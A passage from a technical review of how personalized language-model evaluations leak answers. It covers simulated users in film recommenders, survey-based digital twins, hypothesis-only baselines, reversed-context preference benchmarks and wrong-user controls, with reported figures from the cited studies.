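To reduce such leaks, Zhu and colleagues built SimpleUserSim, which receives only the target film's attributes until the recommender finds the film. It also follows different instructions depending on whether the recommender is chatting, asking a question or making a recommendation. On ReDial, excluding leaks lowered Recall@50 by 7% to 18% of its value with the iEvaLM simulator, but by at most 0.3% with SimpleUserSim.

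The simulator still sometimes leaked titles, because its language model contains a lot of information about films and might, for instance, list a favorite director's best work. Excluding these leaks lowered ChatGPT's Recall@1 on OpenDialKG from 42.9% to 39.1%. Also excluding leaks in the existing conversations, which a better simulator cannot fix, lowered it to 13.8%.

A simulator can reveal the target film without naming it, because the attributes it describes come from that film. Suppose that in a catalog of 8,000 films, one in 10 shares the target's genre, one in 8 its decade and one in 100 its director. If these traits are independent, a simulated user who mentions all three narrows the catalog to 8,000 × 1/10 × 1/8 × 1/100 = 1 film.

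Such a test is a fair measure of whether a system can find a film that someone half remembers, but a poor measure of whether it can help someone who has not decided what to watch.

*Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection and proposes simulated users with no target. These users discover their preferences gradually during the conversation, and the evaluation also measures how well the system draws those preferences out. *Interplay* trains separate models to play the user and the recommender and gives neither a predetermined item, but it still supplies summaries of preferences and target attributes.

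*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* tries to stop simulators from repeating titles in a user's history. It samples up to five items from the history and has a model describe the user's taste without naming them. For example, *The Godfather*, *Goodfellas* and *Casino* are summarized as a liking for morally ambiguous crime dramas. This prevents the simulator from simply copying titles, but if the target is among the sampled items, the description is still partly based on it. Removing the target from the history before writing the description would be safer.

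### Steering text that repeats the question

A steerability test might give a model several statements about an outgoing person and then check whether its answers become more outgoing. The answer key is the direction of the requested change, so nobody has to look at a labeled pair. The test can still leak if the steering statements overlap with the test questions. If the context says "I enjoy meeting new people" and a test question asks the same thing, the model can answer correctly by repeating the statement.

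Comparing the answers with a no-context baseline does not remove this problem, because the model can copy only when the context is present. Copying therefore inflates the apparent gain, as it does with leaky preference pairs. Suppose half of the answers are outgoing without steering, and steering adds 10 percentage points when the model doesn't copy. If the model copies outgoing answers on 30% of the questions, the share of outgoing answers to those questions rises from 50% to 100%, and the observed overall shift is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 points.

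Also steering the model in the opposite direction would not expose the leak either, because it can copy "I avoid meeting new people" just as easily.

Overlap between the steering text and the test questions does no harm if the test only measures whether a model follows explicit statements, but it matters if the test is supposed to show that the model can take on a trait and apply it to new situations. Near-copies are likely if someone writes a large pool of statements about a trait and randomly divides them between the two. Dividing the pool by topic would be safer, for example by steering with statements about parties and testing with questions about work.

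A description of a community can also leak test answers, for example when it summarizes the same forum posts that were used to write the questions. Using older posts for the description and newer ones for the questions would reduce the risk, although a popular opinion may appear in both.

When a model is steered by changing its internal activations, directions meant to serve as controls can still point partly toward the target. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) calls this "alignment leakage", but it is a different problem from the target leakage discussed here.

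### Predicting a person's answers from their other answers

Surveys of real people also raise the problem of deciding when two questions are too similar. In this field, a digital twin is a language model that receives a person's answers to some questions and predicts their answers to others. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides data for such twins from 2,058 people in the United States, who spent an average of almost two and a half hours on the surveys.

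The participants answered 500 questions in three waves. Toubia and colleagues held out 88 of them: 48 from experiments on judgment and bias, and 40 about whether the person would buy a product at a given price. The remaining answers, on subjects such as demographics, personality, reasoning and economic games, made up the twin's context. A fourth wave, two weeks after the third, repeated the held-out questions to measure how consistently people answer.

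The participants produced both the context and the answer key by answering questions. This design avoids the main fault of personas inferred from a test pair, because no outside author looked at a held-out answer and wrote a description to explain it.

The best-known result is an average accuracy of 71.72%, for twins based on GPT-4.1 mini. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy is the share of matching answers. On other questions, a prediction earns partial credit:

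accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of possible answers.

On a scale from 1 to 7, for instance, a prediction that is off by two points earns 1 − 2/6 = 67%. This partial credit makes high scores easy to reach, and even random guessing gets 59.17%. People's answers in the fourth wave matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy.

Toubia and colleagues divide the twins' accuracy by the human figure and report about 88%. By that measure, random guessing would already reach 72%. A more informative calculation starts from random guessing:

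(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 56%.

The twins therefore score a little over halfway from random guessing to people's own consistency. This does not show how much the personal answers help, because a model can beat random guessing by predicting how most people respond, without any information about the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that the original test did not compare the twins with personas based only on demographics.

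On some questions the twins barely differed from one another. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54, even after being given a high or low number meant to sway them. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried its own risk of death, but only 4% of the twins did. In these cases, the model's general knowledge or tendencies seem to have outweighed the person's answers.

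### How close is too close?

Several held-out tasks are related to questions in the context. Both the context and one held-out experiment include choices between lotteries. The context also includes a scale of spending habits, and the held-out pricing task is about purchases. A person's political party appears in the context, and another held-out task measures their support for public policies.

Predicting new answers from related old ones is the purpose of a digital twin, so such links are not leaks in themselves. A leak would require a question so similar that its answer practically settles the held-out one. Toubia and colleagues do not report a check for near-duplicates, so the size of this risk is unknown, but they reduced it by holding out whole tasks. For example, the survey measures conscientiousness with two questionnaires, and randomly splitting single questions could easily have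 put similar items on both sides.

The fourth wave creates a more obvious danger because it repeats earlier questions. Toubia and colleagues suggest that future users could combine all four waves to build twins, which is sensible for predicting answers to entirely new questions. But if someone used the fourth wave as context and the original 88 answers as the test, the model could copy the fourth-wave answers and score 81.72%. That equals the human benchmark, so the leak would look like a perfect simulation of the person.

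Accuracy fell from 71.72% to 68.02% when the twins were given a summary instead of the full set of answers. The summary may have removed answers that the model could copy, but it may equally have removed useful details about the person, so this comparison does not settle whether the twins benefited from near-duplicates.

### Stricter tests of digital twins

Researchers can make the test harder by asking new questions. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, researchers invited the original participants back for entirely new studies and compared their answers with their digital twins' answers. New questions make it less likely that the context contains a near-copy of a test question by accident, but they can't rule it out.

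Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, separated both people and products between training and test. Using the 40 pricing questions and 50 of the participants, they trained their system on 20 people's answers about 20 products. They then tested it on the other 30 people and the other 20 products, which gave 600 cases in each of two waves. The test answers stayed sealed during training.

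Given a person's full set of survey answers, a small GPT-5.4 model correctly predicted 57.3% of purchase decisions in one wave and 55.8% in the other, where guessing at random would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 62.3% and 62.6% with a short context that the system had learned to extract, based on only seven survey questions about spending restraint and unusual brands. People themselves made the same decision as before 85.0% of the time.

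These scores are not evidence that leakage inflated the earlier 71.72%, because they cover one task instead of 17, give no partial credit and come from a different model. The design rules out learning from the test answers. It does not remove near-duplicates from the full set of survey answers, but the seven useful questions are about general habits, so they do not look like copies of a question about buying a particular juice.

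The same three researchers report a related result in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026). They had a model turn each person's survey answers into three profiles, covering background, ways of making decisions, and values. The model never saw the held-out answers, but its instructions for the decision-making profile named many of the biases in the test, so it wrote that profile with information about what the test covered.

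This knowledge seems to have helped little, since the profile on decisions added no significant overall gain. The profile on values helped more, mainly on pricing, where adding it to the background profile raised accuracy by 2.4 points with one model and 3.2 with another. It draws on information such as budget constraints and earlier statements about willingness to pay. These could be legitimate clues to a person's preferences, or some could be too similar to the test questions. Rerunning the test without the answers most similar to its questions would help show which.

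In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated the context from the test by both time and type of survey. They used a long-running Dutch panel, LISS, which repeats some questionnaires regularly and runs others only once. Answers from before 2023 formed the context, and later answers the test. Models predicting answers to the repeated questionnaires received earlier answers only from the one-off surveys, and vice versa. Without this rule, a model could often have copied a person's previous answer to the same question.

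The table shows the share of answers that each model predicted exactly on the repeated questionnaires, for 500 people.

| Information about the person | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Background, such as age and income | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus earlier answers with similar wording | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
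| The same, plus earlier answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

GPT-5.4 got almost half of the answers right with no information about the person. Everything Jia and colleagues added raised its score by only 5.3 points, and more than half of that gain came from background details alone. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because people's answers change over time.

The personal information was more useful for reproducing the spread of answers in the population. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting held-out answers from being able to replace human respondents in a study.

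The bottom two rows also offer a rough check for near-duplicates. For each group of test questions, the researchers searched a person's history for the most similar questions and gave the model the answers to those. This raised the model's score by only 0.6 to 1.3 points over its score with the summary. The gain should have been much larger if the history had contained many near-copies of the test questions.

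## What do tests with the context removed or contradicted show?

Removing the context shows how well a model can do without it, and contradicting the context shows whether the model follows it. Neither test shows whether the context's author knew the label. Language-understanding researchers have used the first test, called a partial-input baseline, since before chatbots were common, and they identified its main limitation.

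### Answering without reading the premise

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To create SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read image captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each type for each caption.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the test items right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. The classifier had learned the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses from captions. They often used words like "nobody" or "no" to contradict a caption, and replaced "dog" with "animal" to write a sentence that followed from the caption.

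The researchers then split the test items by whether this classifier had solved them. The best of three ordinary models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the solved items and 72.7% on the rest. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstated how well it could relate one sentence to another.

Other datasets have the same problem as SNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) applied the same test to ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-answer baseline on six. On one of them, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result using both sentences was 80.6%.

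In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) extended the idea to questions about a text. They made either the question or the passage uninformative, for instance by assigning questions at random. With only the passage intact, a model scored above 50% on 14 of 20 artificial exercises. A model filling in missing verbs from a children's book did better without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). Scores on the well-known SQuAD dataset depended much more on having both the question and the passage. A model scored 79.1 out of 100 on the full task, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton recommended reporting these baselines for new methods as well as new datasets, because a method may improve a score without using the question and passage together.

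*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when language models wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, so hypotheses from different models may share patterns.

### Why a failed shortcut doesn't clear a dataset

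A dataset can be flawed even if a partial-input model does no better than chance on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an example in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They copied each SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself, such as the word "Entailment". A model that reads only the hypothesis gets three identical inputs with three different labels, so it can't beat chance, but a model that also reads the premise can score 100% by copying the label, without understanding any of the sentences.

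A premise-only test would expose that trick, so a second version puts a code word in each sentence. The two words give the label only when combined.

A milder pattern of this kind also appears in the real SNLI data. Adding just the premise's last noun to the hypothesis raised a model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had missed. For example, the word "camera" helped the model label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because children in captions about cameras tend to smile.

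*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input test proves that a cue exists, but not that other models use it.

For preference pairs, the usual partial-input test is the no-context baseline. It can reveal that the chosen response is easy to spot without the context, for example because it is longer or more polished. But it misses target leakage, which is in the context that the test removes. The dataset with the label as its premise is an extreme case of a leaky context, and the hypothesis-only model fails on it just as a no-context baseline would.

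### A benchmark that hardly needs its context

Preference Bench has 1,998 preference pairs that GPT-4 helped to create, each with a criterion for judging the responses. Pitis and colleagues tested nine models on it with and without the criteria. Prometheus-2, a 7B model trained to judge by stated criteria, scored 95.0% without them and 95.1% with them. Adding the criteria changed the nine models' accuracy by −0.4 to +2.2 points.

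This is because the better response in most pairs is clear from the prompt. Prometheus-2 had also trained on data from the same source. A model that ignored every criterion could therefore score 95% on this benchmark, so that score doesn't show that a model uses the criteria. The result doesn't show that the criteria are free of leaks either, since even criteria that stated the answer could add at most five points to Prometheus-2's score. *Personalized RewardBench* has a weaker form of the same problem, because models choose correctly about three-quarters of the time without the user's profile.

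### Two contexts with opposite answers

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which every prompt has two responses and two contexts, and each context makes a different response the better one.

Suppose a model gives response y a score s(y) that doesn't depend on the context, plus a bonus m(c, y) for how well the response matches context c. If y₁ is correct under c₁ and y₂ under c₂, the model gets both items right only when

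m(c₁, y₁) − m(c₁, y₂) > s(y₂) − s(y₁) and

m(c₂, y₂) − m(c₂, y₁) > s(y₁) − s(y₂).

Without a context, both bonuses are zero. Unless the scores are tied, one inequality then holds and the other fails, so accuracy is 50% regardless of s. Length, politeness and general quality are all part of s, so none of them can raise accuracy. The published no-context scores on the criteria range from 49.4% to 52.3%. They may differ from 50% because the researchers scored only one of the two contexts for each prompt.

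GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria and the responses together. The dataset started from about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose two specific criteria that were not direct opposites, then wrote a response to satisfy each. Both responses had to be high quality. It then reviewed its own items and rejected those where a criterion did not clearly favor the intended response. Later, it wrote a scenario to go with each criterion. After further filtering, 11,167 prompts remained, of which 1,000 formed the test set.

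Pitis and colleagues judged 100 items with criteria and 100 with scenarios without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels on 97% and 95% of them, respectively. This is good evidence that the labels follow from the contexts, but it can't show that real users would write such contexts or face such neatly opposed responses. The researchers acknowledge that they accepted a rather easy test in return for reliable labels.

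Models that had not trained on this data still used the context. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.2% without a criterion and 90.1% with one. General quality could not explain this 40-point gain, but shared wording could explain part of it, because m may reward both matching words and understanding the criterion.

The published example, on why pineapple belongs on pizza, shows how this could happen. One criterion asks for "nutritional facts and historical data", and only the matching response contains the words "nutritional" and "historical". The other criterion asks about "economic impact" and the food "industry", and only the other response contains "economic", "impact" and "industry". A program that counted shared words would get both items right.

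The scenarios should have been a stricter test, since GPT-4 Turbo was instructed not to state the criterion in them. But in the same example, one scenario includes the phrase "credible nutritional information and historical context" and the other includes "economic benefits". Pitis and colleagues report no word-matching baseline, so it is unknown how often word matching alone would be enough.

Part of the skill that models learn from the reversal data seems to be specific to that data. Training on it improved a 2B reward model based on Gemma from 76.1% to 96.8% on the criteria. The model improved only from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench, which also pairs responses written for different contexts but was not built to test preferences. The labels in Multifaceted Bench may be less reliable, which would also lower the score.

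### Reversing the preference between real answers

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the reversal design to answers that had not been written to fit a criterion. It used 10,794 comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on creative and everyday subjects. GPT-4o read each question and both answers, but not the user's vote, and wrote one set of criteria favoring the first answer and another favoring the second.

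The table shows accuracy on test examples with new topics. Qwen3 (4B) is a small open model, and the last row shows the same model's accuracy after training on the criteria.

| Model | Criteria that agree with the user's vote | Criteria that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B), no criteria | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
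| Qwen3 (4B), trained on criteria | 97.0% | 97.5% |

The scores in the first row add up to 100%, as the design requires. The untrained models did worse when the criteria opposed the user's choice, which fits the two inequalities above. When the match with the criteria is weak, the model's general preference determines the result on that item, and that preference tends to agree with the user. Averaging over both columns would hide this effect.

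The researchers also trained the 4B model without any criteria, and its average stayed at 50.0%. They take this as confirming the "absence of superficial preference biases" in their data, but without criteria the average has to be 50% whatever cues the answers contain. If the training data also gave each pair both labels, no model could have learned such a bias from it.

Using real answers removes one source of shared wording, but the criteria still leak the label because GPT-4o wrote each set of criteria to favor a particular answer, which then became the label. The contexts fail on timing and on knowledge of the label, as defined earlier, even though GPT-4o never saw the vote.

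GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 72.1% when Jia, Song and colleagues replaced some of the opposing criteria with ones that favored the other answer. They kept most of the original criteria so that the label stayed the same. Real users often want a combination of things that no single answer provides, so the lower figure may be closer to what they would experience.

### Asking for nonsense or bad answers

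A contradictory context tests whether a model will give up its ordinary preferences when told to. Pitis and colleagues tried two such contexts on Preference Bench and on their sample of Chatbot Arena votes. One describes a game with nonsensical responses and random ratings, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. The other is a request for bad examples that includes the instruction, "You should give poor responses higher ratings." A model that fully obeyed this instruction would reverse its choices, so an accuracy of 85% would become 15%.

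| Model (2024 results) | Preference Bench, no context | Preference Bench, nonsense | Preference Bench, bad answers | Chatbot Arena, bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% | 35.2% |
| 7B reward model fine-tuned to use context | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% | 51.8% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% | 64.8% |
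| UltraRM (13B) | 88.8% | 59.7% | 46.7% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 83.1% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 80.0% | 67.8% | 80.1% | 58.9% |

When asked for bad answers, several models mostly kept their ordinary ranking. Llama 3 (70B) scored 80.1% on Preference Bench, almost exactly its score without a context. On Chatbot Arena, seven of the nine models still picked the user's choice more than half the time. Even GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction only in part. It scored 30.9% on Preference Bench, while reversing all its choices would have given 14.6%.

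The 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct scored 85.0% on the reversal data with criteria, so it could clearly use a context. Yet its accuracy on Preference Bench fell by less than two points when the context asked for the opposite of what it normally prefers. The fine-tuned reward model had a similar weakness. It scored 98.5% on the reversal criteria but 51.8% on Chatbot Arena when asked for bad answers. A model that relied on matching words would behave like this, because a request for bad answers shares few distinctive words with either response.

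There are other explanations, though. The Llama 3 models' instructions defined the lowest rating as "extremely poor", which conflicts with a request to rate poor responses higher. UltraRM and the untuned 7B model had never learned to use a context.

The nonsense test is also hard to interpret. A model that tries to apply the nonsense context may prefer the less sensible response and score well below 50%, as Llama 3 Instruct (70B) did. Ties were broken at random, so a model that gave every response the same rating would score about 50%, close to GPT-4 Turbo's seemingly ideal 49.3%.

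### Newer tests of reversed instructions

Later studies have reversed other parts of the instructions, and strong models did better in some of them. *GRP* (2025) asked LLM judges to pick the worse of two answers instead of the better one, then counted the other answer as their choice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro became more accurate, gaining four to five points with a short prompt. These models could follow a reversed goal when it was the task itself and didn't conflict with a rating scale.

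Small judge models can still be unresponsive to changes in the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used medical conversations from HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the rubrics. One model reversed the meaning of a criterion, and another, Qwen 2.5 (7B), judged the same answer again. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Reversing the answer instead of the criterion changed 37.7% of verdicts. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives a wrong dose".

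Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers on the rubric text without the answers, the opposite of a no-context baseline. The classifiers predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance, perhaps partly because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. This test would reveal little for preference pairs in random order, because a classifier can't predict which response was chosen without comparing the rubric with the responses.

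Proprietary judges are not fully reliable either. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions, so a judge that followed the descriptions would give equivalent scores. The numbering affected the judges' scores, and GPT-4o mini had the largest drop in agreement on three of the benchmarks.

Models can also use a context badly by applying it where it doesn't belong. *PairPref* (2026) gives a model one user preference and two situations, only one of which calls for it. When writing answers, the eight models tested applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. In one example, a model advised a coffee lover to "Skip the urn" and visit another shop later, although the situation called for choosing from what was available. By contrast, the Llama models of 2024 often disregarded a context that contradicted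 their usual judgment, but the tasks are too different to show a trend.

### Why a large gain can still be a leak

Comparing a model's scores with the context, without it, and with a contradictory context narrows down what the model is doing, but does not identify a leak.

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| High without the context, little change with it | The test can't show whether the model uses the context |
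| High without the context, still high when the context asks for the opposite | The model largely ignores that context |
| About 50% without the context, about 50% with it | The model can't use the context, or the context contains nothing useful |
| About 50% without the context, high with it | The model uses the context, but the context may be leaky |
| High with the context, and choices reverse when the context does | The model responds to the content of the context, but the context may still be leaky |

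A large gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has understood the preference. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, a user's past choices raised a small reward model's accuracy on one training set from 48.4% to 97.1%, but reversing those choices changed only 14% of initially correct predictions on average. The models may have used other cues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked. On new test data, the same small model scored 53.3% with the history, compared with 49.9% for an ordinary reward model without it.

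Reversing the context can show whether a model uses it, but not whether the context leaks the answer. If each prompt had two opposite contexts that simply stated which response is preferred, a model would score 50% without them and could score 100% with them. Swapping the two contexts would reverse every choice. The model would pass all of these tests even though every context leaks the answer.

Some leaks increase the gain from context, so a larger gain is not better evidence that a test is clean. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the no-context baseline was the same whether or not the criteria's author had seen the user's vote. Only comparing criteria written with and without knowledge of the vote revealed its effect.

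## What does swapping in another person's context show?

If a model does worse with another person's context, it must be using the context in some way, but this doesn't prove that it has learned what its user wants. Another person's context usually covers different subjects, which alone can mislead the model. Swapping also lowers the score when contexts leak answers, because a context that gives away the answer to one test item doesn't help with any other.

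Researchers call this swap a wrong-user control. They give the model the same prompt and candidate responses with someone else's context, then measure the change in score. Unlike the no-context baseline, this control still gives the model the kind of text it normally receives as context.

Researchers usually make the swap by shuffling the contexts among the users. A plain shuffle can leave some people with their own context, which weakens the test. On average, one person keeps their own context regardless of the size of the group, and the chance that nobody does is about 37% (1/e) for all but the smallest groups. Researchers therefore reshuffle until everyone has someone else's context, which is called a derangement. A derangement uses every context exactly once, so the contexts as a whole have the same length, style and format as before.

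### One benefit, three sizes

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) examined the control on LaMP-2, an older task from the LaMP personalization benchmark. A model sorts a news article into one of 15 categories, with a history of six other articles from the same user as context. The test has 1,605 articles from 323 users. The researchers trained a small network to compress each history into eight vectors (lists of numbers), which a 3B language model received along with the article. They trained the network three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

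They then tested the trained system with different histories. For one further comparison, they trained a version that never received a history.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% | |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Other users' articles, matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| No history in training or testing | 77.1% | 2.3 |
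| Only the category labels of the user's own history | 76.7% | 2.7 |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| History hidden in testing only | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's history | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| Only the category labels of a random user's history | 68.0% | 11.4 |

The benefit of having the user's own history is 10.1, 4.8 or 2.3 points, depending on the comparison. The 10.1-point gap comes from the standard wrong-user control and includes the harm from a wrong history. For example, if a random user's history is all about football, the model may put an article on stadium funding under sports instead of politics.

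Hiding the history avoids that harm, and the gap shrinks to 4.8 points. But the comparison is still unfair, because the model was trained to rely on a history it no longer has. The version trained without histories does 2.6 points better than the model whose history is hidden. It is also the realistic alternative for a developer deciding whether to use histories, and using them improves on it by 2.3 points.

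With one more decimal place, the 10.1 points divide into a gain from the right history and a loss from the wrong one:

79.36 − 69.24 = (79.36 − 77.09) + (77.09 − 69.24) = 2.27 + 7.85.

By this calculation, harm from the random history accounts for 78% of the drop in the wrong-user control. The gain from the right history appeared in all three training runs, at 2.1, 2.1 and 2.6 points. Differences this small between separately trained models still call for caution, because repeating one run of a simpler version with the same settings changed its accuracy by one point.

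The pattern doesn't depend on the compression. Romanova and colleagues also pasted the histories into the language model's prompt as plain text, without any training. The model scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with no history and 58.3% with a random user's.

### The person or the topic?

A history taken from another user at random differs from the user's own in subject matter as well as taste. To separate the two, Romanova and colleagues made the replacements progressively more like the original. They measured likeness by cosine similarity, which compares the numerical representations of two texts and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Randomly paired histories had an average similarity of 0.834. The researchers then reassigned the histories to make total similarity as high as possible without giving any user their own. This raised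 the average to 0.900 and cut the gap from 10.1 points to 3.6.

They also assembled artificial histories from several other users' articles. These reached a similarity of 0.948 and left a gap of 1.2 points. When each replacement article also had to match the category of the one it replaced, the gap was 0.9 points. The uncertainty interval for that figure is 0.1 to 1.8 by one method and −0.3 to 2.1 by another, so the true gap could be zero. The model did better with these artificial histories, which contain nothing by the user, than the version trained without any history did.

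Category labels alone account for most of the standard result. The researchers removed the article text from the histories and left only six category names. The model scored 76.7% with the user's own labels and 68.0% with a random user's. This 8.7-point gap is 86% of the standard 10.1-point gap, although the model had never seen label-only histories in training.

The benefit of the user's own history also depended heavily on whether it included the article's category. On the 850 test items where it did, the model scored 9.7 points higher with the user's own history than with the history hidden. On the other 755 items, it scored 0.7 points lower. The model was not just choosing the most common category in the history, because that rule would score only 43.6%.

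Using the categories of a user's past articles to predict the next category is legitimate, not leakage, because those categories would be available in real use. But a score that depends on them is weak evidence that a model understands an individual, since the history of anyone who reads about the same subjects could work equally well.

The size of a wrong-user drop depends on how much the replacement history differs from the original user's. A test maker can get a large drop by picking unrelated histories, so the drop means little without a measure of how well the replacements match.

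### Users the model has not met

All 323 test users had earlier articles in the LaMP-2 training data. A model could therefore learn to recognize a person from their history and recall the usual categories of that person's articles. Predicting each user's most frequent category in the training data would score 67.5%.

To test this, Romanova and colleagues split the users into two halves, trained on one half at a time, and tested on both. The table shows how many points the user's own history gained over each alternative, with 95% intervals.

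| Own history compared with | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| A random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| A hidden history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and text | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new users, the standard control of swapping in a random user's history still produces a drop of 7.9 points. But the user's own history has no clear advantage over a similar user's, or even over a hidden history. The drop is large because a random history does harm, so it isn't evidence of strong personalization.

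In another experiment, the researchers trained the system with each user's history replaced by that of a similar user, who stayed the same throughout. It scored 78.9%, almost as high as the 79.4% reached with users' own histories. When the researchers gave this system the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The replacement history may have helped partly because it always came from the same person, which let the system identify the user it was assigned to, much as patient numbers identified patients in the breast cancer competition. The system may also have learned from the similar content, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

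Romanova and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. LaMP has since replaced the news task, and each history contains only six articles. Matching on category and text does not hold style and preference constant. The models in the split experiment learned from half as many users, which may have made them worse at using histories, and the intervals do not rule out a modest benefit. The experiment also lacks a model trained on each half without histories.

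Results on other tasks are limited. On LaMP's newer film-tagging task, a single training run tested on new users scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Adding a history raised the score by 4.5 to 5 points, regardless of whose it was. On four further LaMP tasks, such as choosing a citation or writing a headline, the user's own history and a random user's gave nearly the same scores.

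An average drop is also little help in identifying who benefits. In the main experiment, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect, but this is weak evidence that only a few people gain from personalization. Each user had only about five test items, so individual results were mostly noise. A simulation in which all users shared the same underlying effect produced results that were almost as unevenly spread.

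### Replacing one record at a time

A more precise control replaces one record in a user's history and leaves the others in place. A record is a situation and what the user did in it, such as a product review and the rating the user gave. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, use this control to train ENOUGH, a method for choosing which parts of a user's history to show a model and when to stop adding more. For each record, they look for three replacements from other users.

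Let ℓ(S) be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer when it has history S. Let S₋ be the same history without the record in question, and let mₖ be one of K replacements, put in the same position. The gains from the user's record and from the replacement are

a = ℓ(S) − ℓ(S₋) and bₖ = ℓ(S₋ + mₖ) − ℓ(S₋).

The record's specificity to the user is then

ρ = max(a, 0) − (1/K) Σ max(bₖ, 0).

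Suppose the user's record raises the log-probability by 0.05, and three replacements change it by 0.03, 0.01 and −0.10. Then ρ is 0.05 − (0.03 + 0.01 + 0)/3, or about 0.037. Subtracting the plain average of the replacements would give 0.07, because the harmful replacement would raise the score. Setting negative values to zero removes this effect, which is the kind of harm that accounted for most of the drop on LaMP-2. The method also gives no credit for specificity if the whole history is worse than no history.

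The replacements must resemble the original in task, situation, length, relevance to the current prompt and, where known, date. The matching ignores what either user did, so it can't favor records that agree or disagree with the answer. Liu and colleagues also delete everything dated at or after the test item, along with exact and near copies of that item. The formula needs the correct answer, but ENOUGH uses it only in training.

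On six LaMP tasks, the user's own records raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.041 per token over no history. The gain was 0.024 with content-matched records from other users and 0.012 with random users' records. Matching the content therefore removed about 40% of the apparent loss from a random swap. Shuffling the users' actions left a gain of 0.018, and swapping the whole history left a gain of 0.005.

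The remaining difference between 0.041 and 0.024 is better evidence of something personal than a random swap can give. It is small in practice, since matched replacements lowered an overall quality index only from 100 to 99.1. Matching succeeded for 87.5% of records. The unmatched records may include the most distinctive ones, which would make the result an underestimate. Liu and colleagues describe the result as the effect of a replacement on a fixed model and make no causal claim about users.

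### Scrambled profiles and mismatched lives

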